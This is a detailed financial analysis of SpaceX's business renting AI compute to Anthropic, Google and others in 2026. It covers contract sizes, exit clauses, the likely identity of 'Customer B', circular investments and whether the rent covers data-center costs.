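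Grok's market position in May gives the same impression. Advisor Perspectives put Grok's share of chatbot web traffic at 3%, against 65% for ChatGPT and 22% for Google's Gemini. Chkaiban estimated that Grok brought in less than $1 billion a year, while Anthropic was on track for more than $40 billion. By late May, more than 50 researchers and engineers had left since the merger, and by late June every xAI co-founder except Musk had gone. Even the purchase of Cursor can count against Grok. In *What SpaceX's Cursor Deal Says About xAI*, Peers argued that Musk would want Cursor mainly because xAI could not catch up with the leaders in coding.

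Being behind would matter less if the rent were secure. Tayur worried that customers could use the same exit clause as SpaceX and leave when they find cheaper compute, which would make the revenue temporary. Lange (2026), in *SpaceX Built an AI Business. Its Best Customers Are Grok's Competitors*, asked whether Google and Anthropic would keep paying or build their own data centers. Other companies are also starting to offer compute for rent. In July, Meta was reportedly in talks to rent compute to Anthropic for up to $10 billion over two years. Moore expected Anthropic to have contingency plans for three, six and twelve months ahead. Dolphin Research was confident about the $100 billion, but said the biggest reasons to value SpaceX at a discount were its short contracts and the difficulty of predicting its future revenue.

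It is hard to find a named analyst who argues this whole view. Chkaiban thought Grok could not fill Colossus, but called the Anthropic deal "a very good business decision". Tayur and Dolphin Research worried about the contracts, but did not conclude that SpaceX had given up on models. Gene Munster of Deepwater Asset Management saw an 80% chance that the Anthropic deal would still exist in two years, and most of his doubt was about Musk, who "can change his mind". Curry came closest, arguing both that customers had no compelling reason to choose Grok and that SpaceX might struggle to keep investing at its rivals' level. The argument combines two separate claims, and Dessai and Advisor Perspectives accept the first but reject the second. They see Grok's weakness as a reason for SpaceX to rent out more.

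Some reports also overstate how much SpaceX already depends on rent. Udinmwen (2026), in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*, says rent from those two companies makes up more than half of SpaceX's income. The whole AI segment brought in 52% of third-quarter revenue, but that includes Grok, X and Cursor. On the terms first disclosed, Anthropic owed $3.75 billion for the quarter, and Google's full fee, which did not yet apply, would have been $2.76 billion. Together, these amounts are about 45% of the quarter's $14.6 billion revenue. Anthropic signed up for more capacity during the year, so its actual payments may have been higher.

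### Musk's three positions

Musk's statements differed most in August 2026. On the August 4 results call, he told investors that Grok was making rapid progress and that training on a quarter century of SpaceX data would make it "by far the best engineer". Later that month, on the day SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor, he told Cursor's staff by video that SpaceX's AI unit had fallen behind its competitors and that he was not used to losing, according to The Information's *Inside Musk's First Address to Cursor*.

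Musk was selling a growth story to investors and trying to get more out of employees, and he told each audience what suited his purpose. He had a reason to exaggerate to both, so his private remarks to employees are not necessarily closer to his real opinion than his public ones.

Musk could also believe all of it. He might want to win at AI models, think he is currently losing, and rent out chips in the meantime because the rent is very good. The size of the role he gives the rentals has changed over time. In May, the Anthropic deal was short-term and SpaceX might need the chips back. In August, when the UBS analyst John Hodulik asked how SpaceX would divide its new capacity between tenants and Grok, Musk guessed that training Grok would take about 10% of the company's compute and said that far more would go to inference or to renting. That leaves room for an ambitious Grok, but under such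 a plan SpaceX would also rent out a very large amount of computing power for as long as it could find tenants.

### Where the views part

Four factual questions separate the three views:

- Who are the customers, and how much of the rent depends on Anthropic? A business with many tenants can survive losing one. If most of the money comes from a single company, the contracts are only as durable as that company's needs and its ability to pay.
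- How firmly are the two sides bound? The end dates in 2029 suggest a long commitment, but the exit clauses could make the contracts much shorter in practice.
- Does the rent cover the cost of the data centers? Chkaiban's reasoning was about a site SpaceX had already paid for, while most of the growth in the forecasts would come from sites it still has to build.
- Is there enough capacity for both the customers and Grok? If there is, SpaceX can be a landlord and a serious AI developer at once. If not, it will have to choose between them.

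## Who the customers are and how much depends on Anthropic

SpaceX's three named tenants all develop their own AI models, so each competes to some degree with Grok. Anthropic is by far the largest tenant. It has agreed to pay much more than the $1.25 billion a month in its May contract, so the $41.1 billion total is out of date. How much contracted revenue SpaceX has from other customers depends on who the unnamed fourth customer is.

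### Why rivals rent from SpaceX

Anthropic needed chips quickly because it was growing far faster than anyone can build data centers. At its developer conference in May, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had planned to grow tenfold in 2026 but had grown 80-fold on an annualized basis in the first quarter, according to the newsletter The Business Engineer. That means it roughly tripled in size in three months, since a company that triples every quarter is 81 times as big after a year.

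Anthropic said in its draft S-1 that it had sought more capacity than its big cloud partners were willing to provide, and that they increasingly saw it as a competitor, according to a Wall Street Journal account relayed by Parekh (2026) in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that Anthropic warned in its public S-1 that Amazon, Google and Microsoft might "prioritize their own compute needs" and could learn about its business by supplying it.

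So Anthropic was already renting from its rivals. SpaceX has the same conflict of interest, but Grok is a much smaller competitor than Google's Gemini, and SpaceX had chips already running.

Many of the alternatives had not been built. Parekh counts at least 47 large US data center projects that developers or local opposition delayed, withdrew or blocked in 2026, and cites an estimate by the research firm Bernstein that only about 35% of the planned pipeline is credible. Some of the capacity Anthropic has ordered elsewhere depends on the supplier finding a site or the money. For example, $34.9 billion of its commitment to the neocloud Lambda ends if Lambda fails to secure a lease on its facility, according to the version of the S-1 that Anthropic filed on November 2 (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *Anthropic, Amended*).

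Anthropic pays more to get compute quickly. In the same filing, it reported spending $5.0 billion in the third quarter on compute under short-term commitments, and said this compute "currently costs significantly more" than similar capacity under its multi-year contracts. The $5.0 billion was about half of its total spending on compute and infrastructure that quarter. Partly as a result, its compute costs rose from 48 to 58 cents per dollar of revenue.

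Anthropic plans to replace the short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity as it comes online. Some of the new capacity will come from a program called Anthropic Direct, in which partners provide the land, power and buildings, and Anthropic leases the chips.

Google gave a similar reason for its deal, calling the SpaceX chips "bridge capacity" to meet surging demand for Gemini Enterprise, its AI product for businesses, according to The Next Web's *Google will pay SpaceX $920 million a month for AI compute*. Reflection AI, by contrast, is a barely two-year-old startup that develops open-source models, and few startups of that age could pay for a large data center of their own.

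These explanations make it less likely that SpaceX has found a lasting business, at least with its current customers. Google described the computing power it was buying as temporary, and Anthropic has said the same of its short-term compute, most or all of which probably comes from SpaceX. But Google's "bridge" contract runs for 33 months, and Anthropic has kept adding to its short-term compute.

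### From $45 billion to $120.5 billion

The May contract was worth about $45 billion. Two larger figures for Anthropic's total commitment came out in the fall, both from its preparations to sell shares.

| Date | Where the figure comes from | Total through 2029 | Full monthly fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 20 | SpaceX's S-1 | About $45 billion | $1.25 billion |
| September 29 | Anthropic's confidential draft, reported by Reuters | Up to $84.5 billion | Not reported |
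| October 26 | Anthropic's public S-1 | Up to $120.5 billion | About $3.1 billion, from December |

Reuters made the middle figure, $84.5 billion, public, and 龙's *Anthropic与SpaceX算力协议规模曝光，最高达845亿美元较此前披露翻倍* summarized the report for Chinese readers the next day. The total rose by another $36 billion in under four weeks. Some of that increase may have been agreed earlier, because the draft Reuters saw could already have been out of date. But Anthropic wrote in October that it had signed and amended several agreements with SpaceX "between May and October 2026", so the two companies were still making changes around the time the draft leaked. Anthropic repeated the $120.5 billion and the $3.1 billion in a filing on November 10, according to 钛媒体's *Anthropic披露：已与SpaceX签订最高1205亿美元英伟达GPU算力协议* (2026).

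The monthly fee grew about two and a half times between May and October, and the total grew slightly more. In *Anthropic and SpaceX*, a comparison of the two companies' filings, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) noticed that the new total of $120.5 billion is hard to reach by May 2029, when the original contract was due to end. By the newsletter's calculation, Anthropic would reach it between late July and early December 2029, depending on what the company pays before December 2026.

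SpaceX's accounts help narrow that range. If Anthropic is the customer that SpaceX calls "Customer B", it had paid about $6.5 billion by the end of September. If it then paid between its third-quarter average and the full $3.1 billion in each of October and November, $108 billion to $111 billion would remain, enough for 35 or 36 months at the full fee. The money would run out in October or November 2029, almost exactly three years after the full fee begins. Either the agreements now last longer than the one SpaceX described in May, or the "up to" figure includes a good deal of money that Anthropic does not expect to spend.

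If the contracts run to full term, SpaceX will be one of Anthropic's biggest suppliers. The draft S-1 put Anthropic's commitments at $111 billion to Google Cloud and $110 billion to Amazon, under cloud agreements spread over seven to ten years. The SpaceX total is larger than either and covers only about three and a half years. Cape Fear Advisors estimates that SpaceX gets more per month on average than any other supplier Anthropic names.

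### Customer B

SpaceX last named Anthropic in a filing on June 12, in its final prospectus, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Its quarterly reports since then have identified large customers by letter rather than by name.

Customer B accounted for 19.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the second quarter of 2026, which The Next Web said at the time pointed to Anthropic. The share rose to 34.5% in the third quarter. Bloomberg reported on October 29 that Customer B was Anthropic. It cited one unnamed person familiar with the matter; Anthropic declined to comment and SpaceX did not respond (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue*).

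The sums support the anonymous source's account, which would be weak evidence alone because it comes from one person. In the second quarter, 19.5% of revenue was about $1.5 billion, close to the $1.6 billion from new cloud agreements that probably came almost entirely from Anthropic. In the third quarter, Customer B paid $5.03 billion, while Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term compute. Neither company has connected the two amounts, and Cape Fear Advisors declined to treat the match as proof. Still, it seems unlikely that SpaceX has another customer of that size.

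Anthropic now brings SpaceX more revenue than the US government, which was its main source of income for years. Only Anthropic and one other customer each accounted for more than 10% of revenue in the third quarter. The other, probably several government agencies counted together, made up 16.6%, down from about a fifth in 2025, according to 杨 (2026), in *SpaceX最大单一客户曝光，Anthropic每月付款逾30亿美元，Q3营收占比超1/3*. Musk expects NASA's share alone to fall below 5% in 2026.

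The AI segment depends even more heavily on Anthropic. Customer B accounted for $5.03 billion, or about two-thirds, of the segment's $7.6 billion in third-quarter revenue. Reflection AI accounted for $450 million, and everything else brought in about $2.1 billion. The segment made its first profit that quarter, and it would almost certainly have made a loss without Anthropic's money.

Customer B's payments also show that Anthropic had expanded its deal before the unnamed customer's contract was due to start. Customer B paid an average of $1.68 billion a month from July to September, compared with $1.25 billion a month under the May terms.

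### Is the fourth customer Anthropic?

SpaceX has not named the customer due to start paying $1.11 billion a month in December, and no news report seems to have identified it. The claim that it is Anthropic is an inference from sums and dates.

These figures come from the draft that Reuters reported. Anthropic had added about $39.5 billion to the original $45 billion, for a total of $84.5 billion. At $1.11 billion a month, the added amount would pay for a little under 36 months. If the May and September contracts each lasted three years, they would total about $85 billion.

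The dates are also consistent with Anthropic being the unnamed customer. SpaceX closed the fourth deal in early September, and Reuters reported the larger Anthropic total at the end of that month. The unnamed customer's fee starts on December 1, and Anthropic expects SpaceX to have delivered all its capacity in December. Anthropic has to add about $1.4 billion a month to its third-quarter average to reach $3.1 billion, and a contract worth $1.11 billion a month would account for most of that increase.

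There are two problems with this. First, the six-month, $6.7 billion deal that SpaceX mentioned in August fits the draft equally well, because its average monthly fee is almost the same. If Anthropic signed *that* deal for three years, it would add the same $40 billion or so. SpaceX might have called it six months of business because it counted only the payments the customer could not avoid, and one of Anthropic's agreements does have an initial period that ends in March 2027, six months after the August deal's October start. In that case the September contract could belong to someone else. (The August and September deals may also be a single contract, in which case this problem disappears.)

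The second problem is that Customer B was already paying about $430 million a month more than the May fee. If Anthropic kept up those extra payments until May 2029, they would add about $15 billion. The original contract, the extra payments and the fourth contract would then total about $100 billion, well above the $84.5 billion in the draft. The extra payments may have been temporary, or Anthropic may have agreed to them after writing the draft, but the figures still match less closely than they first seem to.

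Johnsen did not name the customer, but that is little evidence that it isn't Anthropic. SpaceX had announced Anthropic as a customer in May, but by September it had stopped naming the company in its filings.

There is less evidence for the other candidates. Some people guessed OpenAI. Musk was fighting OpenAI in court this year, but that doesn't rule it out, since he rented Anthropic a data center three months after calling it "evil". Microsoft is more plausible because it reportedly held talks with SpaceX over the summer. The Pentagon is less likely because ServerNews reported that the fourth customer was an AI business.

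SpaceX's target of a $100 billion annual rate by the end of the year makes it slightly more likely that Anthropic is the fourth customer. Dolphin Research's breakdown allows $44 billion to $46 billion for everything except compute rental. If Anthropic is the fourth customer, the rental contracts add about $50 billion, for a total of roughly $95 billion. If it is not, they add about $63 billion, and SpaceX should pass its target by $7 billion or more. The first case fits better because Musk isn't known for setting targets too low. But Dolphin Research's figures are estimates, and an error of a few billion dollars for Grok or Starlink would make the comparison unreliable.

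Anthropic is therefore the most likely single candidate, but the evidence for this is far weaker than for its being Customer B. SpaceX's accounts for the first quarter of 2027 should help. A separate customer paying $1.11 billion a month would bring in $3.3 billion that quarter, or about 13% of revenue if SpaceX's revenue has reached $100 billion a year by then. That is large enough that SpaceX would have to list the customer by letter, as it does with Customer B. The accounts for the current quarter will be less useful because they can include only one month's payment.

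### The two cases

The next table uses Anthropic's October terms and the full fees of the other customers. Amounts are annual rates in billions of dollars.

| | Fourth customer is Anthropic | Fourth customer is someone else |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 37.2 (74%) | 37.2 (59%) |
| Google | 11.0 (22%) | 11.0 (17%) |
| Reflection AI | 1.8 (4%) | 1.8 (3%) |
| Unnamed customer | Included in Anthropic's total | 13.3 (21%) |
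| Total | 50.0 | 63.4 |
| Total without Anthropic | 12.8 | 26.2 |

Under the terms SpaceX first disclosed, Anthropic accounted for only 36% of the $41.1 billion. Its share is well over half in both columns here, so SpaceX depends on one tenant whatever the answer to the puzzle. Depending on that answer, losing Anthropic would leave SpaceX with either a rental business of about $13 billion a year, nearly all of it from Google, or one twice that size with a second large customer.

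The table has no separate entry for the six-month business from August. If that business belongs to another customer, the second total would be about $77 billion a year and Anthropic's share would fall just below half. That total would be more than $20 billion above SpaceX's target, so the August business is probably already part of one of the contracts in the table.

In late May, staff at the US securities regulator asked SpaceX whether it had considered publishing its agreements with Anthropic. A company normally has to publish a contract if its business is "substantially dependent" on it. According to Cape Fear Advisors, SpaceX replied on June 1 that the agreements did not meet that test, partly because the chips "would easily be redeployed to other customers" or used for its own models.

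This was a reasonable answer in June. Other companies can use the same GPUs, and SpaceX signed Google and Reflection AI within weeks. The answer is less convincing at $3.1 billion a month, because replacing that revenue would take more than three new customers the size of Google. If Anthropic leaves for cheaper chips while the shortage continues, other developers will probably take its place, though perhaps at a lower price. But if it leaves because demand for AI has weakened, those developers will be cutting back too.

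### Can Anthropic pay?

Anthropic's revenue was $17.0 billion in the third quarter, more than three times what Customer B paid SpaceX. At the full fee, it will owe SpaceX $9.3 billion a quarter, nearly as much as the $9.9 billion it spent on compute and infrastructure from all its suppliers in the third quarter. Anthropic can afford this if it keeps growing quickly, or if the SpaceX chips replace capacity it would otherwise rent elsewhere.

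*Anthropic, Amended*, by Cape Fear Advisors, sets out two paths for Anthropic's revenue over the next four quarters. If revenue keeps growing at the third quarter's percentage rate, it would total about $194 billion, and a year of SpaceX's full fee would take 19% of it. On the slower path, revenue would total about $82 billion and the fee would take 46%. Anthropic would struggle to keep paying that much to one supplier while also paying for its long-term contracts.

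Much of Anthropic's revenue could also disappear faster than its bills. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Herrera and Kahn, 2026) reports that about 80% of the company's first-half revenue came from businesses that pay by usage, and that many customers can cut back or leave with little or no notice. Parekh adds that two customers provided around a fifth of first-half revenue, and that Microsoft and Meta have already reduced their spending on Claude. Anthropic has been trying to move businesses onto multi-year contracts with minimum payments, which would make its income steadier.

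SpaceX's rent therefore depends on how much other companies decide to use Claude each month. So far they have mostly decided to use more. Anthropic's revenue rose 47% in the third quarter, although the increase in dollars was smaller than in the second.

### Who owns a stake in whom

Several of the companies in these contracts also invest in one another. Google has the most connections. It rents computing power from SpaceX, and it owns about 5% of the company, a stake worth around $85 billion, according to Parsewise's *A Story in Numbers*, an analysis of the S-1. That size is plausible, since $85 billion is 4.8% of SpaceX's value at the offering price. Google has also made what Forlini describes as a significant investment in Anthropic. It supplies Anthropic with computing power, buys its models and competes with it.

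Google therefore profits a little when Anthropic pays SpaceX, but the stake probably doesn't affect its behavior much. If Anthropic moved a dollar of spending from SpaceX to Google Cloud, Google would gain the whole dollar in sales and bear only about five cents of SpaceX's lost revenue through its shares, so it still has a strong reason to compete for Anthropic's business. Google also had a commercial reason to rent computing power from SpaceX, and there is no evidence that it agreed to pay more because it is a shareholder.

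Nvidia's position has drawn more criticism. It invested about $800 million in Reflection AI last year, according to *SpaceX Reflection AI deal* (Constantin, 2026). Nvidia sells chips to SpaceX, SpaceX rents them to Reflection AI, and Reflection AI can pay the rent partly with Nvidia's money. In September, Nvidia was also reportedly in talks to put up to $10 billion into Anthropic's share sale, according to a headline on Wallstreetcn, the Chinese business site that published 龙's article.

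Circular deals like these can make demand look stronger than it is. If a supplier gives its customers the money to buy its products, their orders are weak evidence that anyone else wants what those customers make. This is a fair concern about Reflection AI. Nvidia's $800 million would cover a little over five months of Reflection's rent, and the full contract costs $6.3 billion, so Reflection will need much more money from investors or a lot of paying customers.

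The objection is weaker for the Anthropic contracts. An investment of $10 billion would cover only about three months of Anthropic's full fee, and Anthropic already takes in more than that from its customers each quarter. The objection is strongest for Reflection AI, which accounts for no more than 4% of SpaceX's contracted rent.

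## How firmly the customers and SpaceX are bound

The 2029 end dates apply only if neither side ends the contract earlier. In every contract with public exit terms, either side can do so on 90 days' notice after an initial period. The table gives the earliest exit dates.

| Contract | First day for notice | Earliest end |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June terms | Early August 2026 | Early November 2026 |
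| Anthropic, October terms (two agreements) | January and March 2027 | Early April and late May 2027 |
| Google | January 1, 2027 | About April 1, 2027 |
| Reflection AI | About October 1, 2026 | About the end of December 2026 |
| Unnamed customer | Not public | Not public |

Reflection AI got almost the same exit terms as Anthropic had in June. Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026) reports that either company can give notice after the first three months. Those three months ended around the start of October, and no outlet seems to have reported either company giving notice. Google's initial period is longer and ends on December 31, 2026.

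### Three years or 180 days

SpaceX wrote in its May 20 filing that Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, but that either party could end the agreement on 90 days' notice. Headlines such as Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) focused on the payments, although Bloomberg also reported the termination right.

Eight days later, Musk wrote on X that SpaceX had "not committed to leasing Colossus for years". He called the deal a "180-day lease with 90-day notice mutual cancellation thereafter", according to Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term*. He added that SpaceX, not Anthropic, had asked for the short term. The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease* treated this as a contradiction, and contrasted a three-year deal worth $45 billion with a six-month one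 worth at most $7.5 billion.

Both descriptions can be true of one contract. Suppose a tenant signs a three-year lease that either side may end after six months. The landlord can truthfully describe it as an agreement to pay rent for three years, and the tenant as a commitment of only six months.

SpaceX amended the filing on June 1 to add that the right to give notice begins after three months. Cape Fear Advisors dates the signing to May 3, so the three months would end on August 3 and 90 days' notice would end on November 1, 182 days after the signing. Musk's 180 days therefore seems to include the notice period. Taken literally, his wording would mean 180 days followed by 90 days' notice, or about nine months, but the filing supports six months, and SpaceX is legally answerable for what it files.

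The contract continues until May 2029 unless one side ends it, so "180-day lease" is a slightly misleading name. A real 180-day lease would end after 180 days unless both sides agreed to renew it. The $7.5 billion is closer to a minimum than a maximum, since the deal could have ended at six months but didn't have to.

### SpaceX's letter to the regulator

The day after Musk's posts, the US securities regulator's staff asked SpaceX about publishing the Anthropic agreements. SpaceX replied on June 1 that its business was not "substantially dependent" on them, arguing that it could easily find another use for the chips. It also cited either party's right to leave "without adverse contractual consequences", which it called "inconsistent with the substantial dependence requirement", according to Cape Fear Advisors. SpaceX said it had negotiated for the termination provision partly to get this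 flexibility.

The exit is the weaker of the two reasons, because Anthropic has the same right to leave, and a company that relies on one customer is in more danger if that customer can leave in three months. SpaceX's own right to leave does suggest that it thought it could manage without Anthropic, but the argument works only if SpaceX can find new tenants quickly. It probably could have in the summer of 2026, when Sean Cray of Moody's told Quiroz-Gutierrez that other companies would probably want the same compute.

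Cape Fear Advisors disagreed with SpaceX. It argued that a business with $18.7 billion of revenue in 2025 clearly depends on a contract worth $15 billion a year, and it took the regulator's question as a sign that the contract was material. The size comparison is a strong point, but the regulator's staff had only asked a question. SpaceX had still not published the agreements when it sold its shares ten days after its reply, so the staff evidently did not insist on publication.

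As a result, outsiders have only short summaries of these contracts. The phrase about "adverse contractual consequences" suggests that a party that leaves pays no termination fee. The summaries give no details of service guarantees or what happens if part of the site fails.

### Google's September deadline

Google negotiated an extra right to end its contract early. If SpaceX had not made the promised GPUs available by September 30, it had one more month to do so. After that, Google could end the contract immediately or keep the GPUs already delivered and pay proportionally less, according to the filing quoted by PYMNTS. For example, if SpaceX had delivered 88,000 of the 110,000 GPUs, Google could have cut its monthly fee from $920 million to $736 million.

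Cape Fear Advisors saw this clause as evidence that SpaceX still had to build the capacity. The newsletter also argued that no owner would wait until October to charge the full fee for chips that were already running, because three months of Google's full fee is $2.76 billion. The second argument is less convincing because Anthropic also got a reduced fee for its first two months, when most of its chips had been running for some time.

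Neither company seems to have said publicly whether SpaceX met the deadline. On October 20, Gerut still listed the Google deal among the reasons for SpaceX's AI revenue growth. Two days later, SpaceX filed its third-quarter report, which reported no material change to its warning to investors about customers leaving. Both dates fell within the extra month, before Google could use its right to leave.

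SpaceX did not announce that Anthropic's monthly fee grew about two and a half times between June and October, although Cape Fear Advisors had expected in July that any important change to these contracts would show up in a filing. Cape Fear Advisors counted ten of the short reports that companies file on major events, and only one, on the purchase of Cursor, reported a major new or amended contract. SpaceX's silence since September is therefore not good evidence that it delivered in full to Google. It might also have stayed quiet about a partial delivery, although it would have been harder to keep quiet if Google had left altogether.

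SpaceX had a good chance of meeting the deadline. It added about 0.4 gigawatts of capacity between March and the end of June, roughly twice what Google's chips need, though Grok and the other tenants needed some of it too. Google also had reason to be patient if the chips came late. Its cloud division's backlog of contracted work had nearly doubled in one quarter to more than $460 billion, according to The Straits Times' *SpaceX inks $38.7 billion computing power deal with Google* (2026). SpaceX most likely delivered the chips, or enough of them that Google preferred to stay.

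SpaceX's accounts for the first quarter of 2027 should settle the question. Google's full fee would bring in $2.76 billion that quarter, about 11% of SpaceX's revenue if the company has reached its $100 billion annual rate by then. That would be just enough to require SpaceX to list Google as a large customer, though not by name.

### Anthropic's longer initial periods

Under the June terms, either Anthropic or SpaceX could have given notice to cancel from early August. Instead, they expanded the deal to as much as $120.5 billion and agreed to longer initial periods. In its October filing, Anthropic described two agreements whose "non-cancelable periods" end in January and March 2027. After those periods, either side can cancel on 90 days' notice, as before.

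Cape Fear Advisors calculates that the agreements could end in early April and at the end of May, assuming that the initial periods finish at the start of January and March. If the periods run to the end of those months, the end dates would be up to a month later.

Anthropic is now committed to a much larger fee, but it is not locked in for much longer than before. When it signed in May, it could not leave for about six months. As of its October filing, it could not leave one agreement for five more months, or the other for seven.

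### The fourth contract's exit

SpaceX has not said how the unnamed customer can end its contract. The best clue is its general description of its cloud contracts. In August, it wrote that either party could generally end them on 90 days' notice after an initial period of "a number of months". In October, it added that they typically last three years.

If the fourth contract began with a three-month initial period, as Anthropic's and Reflection AI's did, either side could give notice from about March 1, 2027, and the contract could end around May 30. Cape Fear Advisors gives almost the same dates for Anthropic's second agreement. The similar dates make it a little more likely that Anthropic is the unnamed customer, but another customer's contract could easily have the same ones.

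With that initial period, the customer would owe at least six payments of $1.11 billion, a total of $6.66 billion. This almost exactly matches the six-month business that SpaceX mentioned in August, although the start dates still differ.

### The least each customer must pay

Suppose that each customer gives notice on the first possible day and pays until the contract ends.

Google's full fee starts on October 1. Google gives notice on January 1 and leaves around April 1, after six full payments totaling $5.5 billion. Its reduced fee for the months before October would add an unknown amount. Reflection AI also makes six payments, totaling $900 million.

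Under the June terms, Anthropic would have paid about $1.6 billion for May and June, then four full payments of $1.25 billion before leaving in early November, for a total of about $6.6 billion. Cape Fear Advisors put the minimum at $3.8 billion because it counted the 90 days' notice but not the three months before it.

Anthropic's October terms allow only a rough calculation, which has three parts:

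- Anthropic had paid about $6.5 billion by the end of September, assuming it is the customer that SpaceX calls Customer B.
- For October and November together, it probably owed between $3.4 billion and $6.2 billion.
- From December, it owes about $3.1 billion a month. Neither company has said how this is split between the two agreements. If nearly all of it belongs to the agreement that can end in April, Anthropic must make four payments, or $12.4 billion. If nearly all of it belongs to the other, it must make six, or $18.6 billion.

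| | Least the customer must pay | Total if the contract runs to the end | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June terms | $6.6 billion | About $45 billion | 15% |
| Google | $5.5 billion, plus its reduced fee | $30.4 billion | 18% |
| Reflection AI | $0.9 billion | $6.3 billion | 14% |
| Unnamed customer, if it has a three-month initial period | $6.7 billion | Not public | Unknown |
| Anthropic, October terms | $22 billion to $31 billion | Up to $120.5 billion | 18% to 26% |

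The minimum payments under Anthropic's June terms and the Google and Reflection AI contracts total $13.0 billion, about 16% of the roughly $82 billion that those contracts would pay in full. SpaceX counted $14.1 billion in contracted sales from the same three customers. The closeness of the two figures suggests that SpaceX also left out most of the payments that customers could avoid by leaving.

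No customer with public terms has to stay for more than about seven months, counting from December 2026. SpaceX therefore can't be sure of collecting the $41.1 billion annual rate for a whole year, though all four may well stay that long.

### How neocloud contracts differ

Neoclouds such as CoreWeave usually ask for a much firmer commitment. They rent out GPUs for several years at a time on "take-or-pay" terms, which means the customer owes the fee whether or not it uses the chips.

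Anthropic's filings allow a direct comparison between SpaceX and the neoclouds, since Anthropic rents from both. It has committed to buy at least $475 billion of cloud computing from its main suppliers, including the neoclouds Lambda and Nscale, and it must pay much of this even if its customers use Claude very little, according to Kahn. Cape Fear Advisors reads the SpaceX deal as the only one among Anthropic's named suppliers that either side can end on 90 days' notice. By contrast, Anthropic's lease with the data-center company TeraWulf is for twenty years.

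The other contracts also have ways out. About $213.8 billion of Anthropic's $895.4 billion in total commitments carries termination rights or depends on conditions, such as whether the supplier can get financing, buildings or permits. Nscale, for example, has promised only its "best efforts" to get financing. Like Google's September deadline, these conditions matter mainly before the supplier delivers, and they don't help a customer that has received its chips and no longer wants them.

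Neoclouds need firm contracts because they typically borrow to buy chips, and lenders want to know that the rent will last long enough to repay them. SpaceX could be more flexible with Anthropic. It had already bought most of the chips for Grok, and although it also has debts, it can borrow based on its whole business instead of a single contract.

In October, Musk wrote on X that debt markets had almost closed to companies that relied on AI data centers for their revenue, and predicted "guppy-level death and consolidation" among neoclouds. He was talking about his competitors, so he had a reason to exaggerate. But if lenders are pulling back, some of the capacity Anthropic has ordered elsewhere will come late or not at all. As Cape Fear Advisors points out, Anthropic would then have to keep renting from SpaceX longer.

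Anthropic pays extra for short-term compute, and it has good reason to want some it can cancel. As of June, its customers had committed to only about $10.8 billion of future purchases, a small fraction of what Anthropic has promised to pay its suppliers. If demand for Claude fell, the SpaceX contracts would be among the few large commitments it could end within months.

### Renting from a competitor

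A take-or-pay contract also protects the customer, because the owner has promised to keep supplying the chips. SpaceX has made that promise only for the initial period and the 90 days after notice. From early 2027, it can give notice to Anthropic, which competes with it for the same users.

Anthropic could not easily replace that much compute in three months. The chipmaker AMD plans to supply it with a gigawatt in the first half of 2027, and TeraWulf's 401 megawatts should start arriving late that year. Anthropic expects to pay nearly all of the $213.8 billion in conditional or terminable commitments after September 2027, so most of that capacity will probably come even later. Cape Fear Advisors thinks Anthropic would drop SpaceX before any other supplier. That is plausible for late 2027 or 2028, but for much of 2027 Anthropic will probably need SpaceX's chips too much to end the contract.

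Either side could also threaten to give notice in order to renegotiate the price. SpaceX could demand more while chips are scarce, and the customers could demand to pay less if chips become plentiful. The monthly fees may therefore change even if every customer stays until 2029.

In his May posts, Musk wrote that SpaceX would give Anthropic "a reasonable off-ramp" and "won't leave them hanging". But he also said that SpaceX might need the chips back "if compute gets super tight", which is when Anthropic would have the most trouble finding replacements. Neither company has described the off-ramp as part of the contract, so Anthropic may have no guarantee beyond the 90 days.

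Musk also wrote on X that SpaceX could take its chips back if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity. The Business Engineer notes that nobody has confirmed that the contract contains such a clause. The clause would matter most during the initial periods, or if it let SpaceX cut off access without notice, because SpaceX will soon be able to end the agreements without giving a reason. It is also unclear who would decide what counts as harm, and SpaceX, as a competitor, would not be a neutral judge.

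A customer that lost its chips would still own its AI models. Google keeps the rights to its content, models and data, according to Verdict, and Anthropic has similar protection. Google also has many data centers of its own, so losing 110,000 GPUs would hurt it far less than losing SpaceX's capacity would hurt Anthropic. Reflection AI may be the most exposed for its size. It rents the GB300s partly to train its models, and a big training run can take months, so 90 days' notice might force it to move an unfinished run to another site or abandon it.

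## Does the rent cover the cost of the data centers?

At current prices, the rent would pay back the cost of the chips and buildings in roughly one to two years. That is quick for equipment that might last five years, but every customer whose contract terms are public can leave before SpaceX recovers that cost. SpaceX's AI segment spends far more cash than it takes in, because it keeps buying chips for capacity that has not opened yet.

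### Results so far

The AI segment went from a large loss to a small profit in two quarters. The table shows the first three quarters of 2026 in billions of dollars.

| | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI revenue | 0.82 | 2.56 | 7.56 |
| AI operating income | −2.47 | −1.26 | 0.43 |
| AI capital spending | 7.7 | 15.8 | 16.4 |
| SpaceX's total capital spending | 10.1 | 18.4 | 19.6 |

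Rented computing accounts for most of the improvement. In the second quarter, it brought the segment $1.6 billion in revenue. The third-quarter filing does not show rent separately, but it splits the segment's revenue into $7.02 billion from "solutions and infrastructure" and $538 million from advertising, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026). *SpaceX越来越像一家AI算力公司* (黄, 2026) reports that the $7.02 billion includes $608 million from Cursor. About $5.5 billion came from Reflection AI and the customer that is almost certainly Anthropic.

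That leaves only about $0.9 billion for Google's reduced fee, Grok, subscriptions to X and everything else. In Dolphin Research's breakdown of the $100 billion target, Grok alone earns $8 billion a year by December, or $2 billion a quarter. Grok would have to more than double its revenue in a few months to reach that.

Between the second and third quarters, the segment's revenue grew by $5.0 billion and its costs grew by $3.3 billion, to $7.1 billion. Some of the cost increase came with Cursor, and some came from new data centers. SpaceX does not report the rental business's costs separately, but the segment's costs also include training Grok, so the rentals alone probably earned much more than the segment's $431 million.

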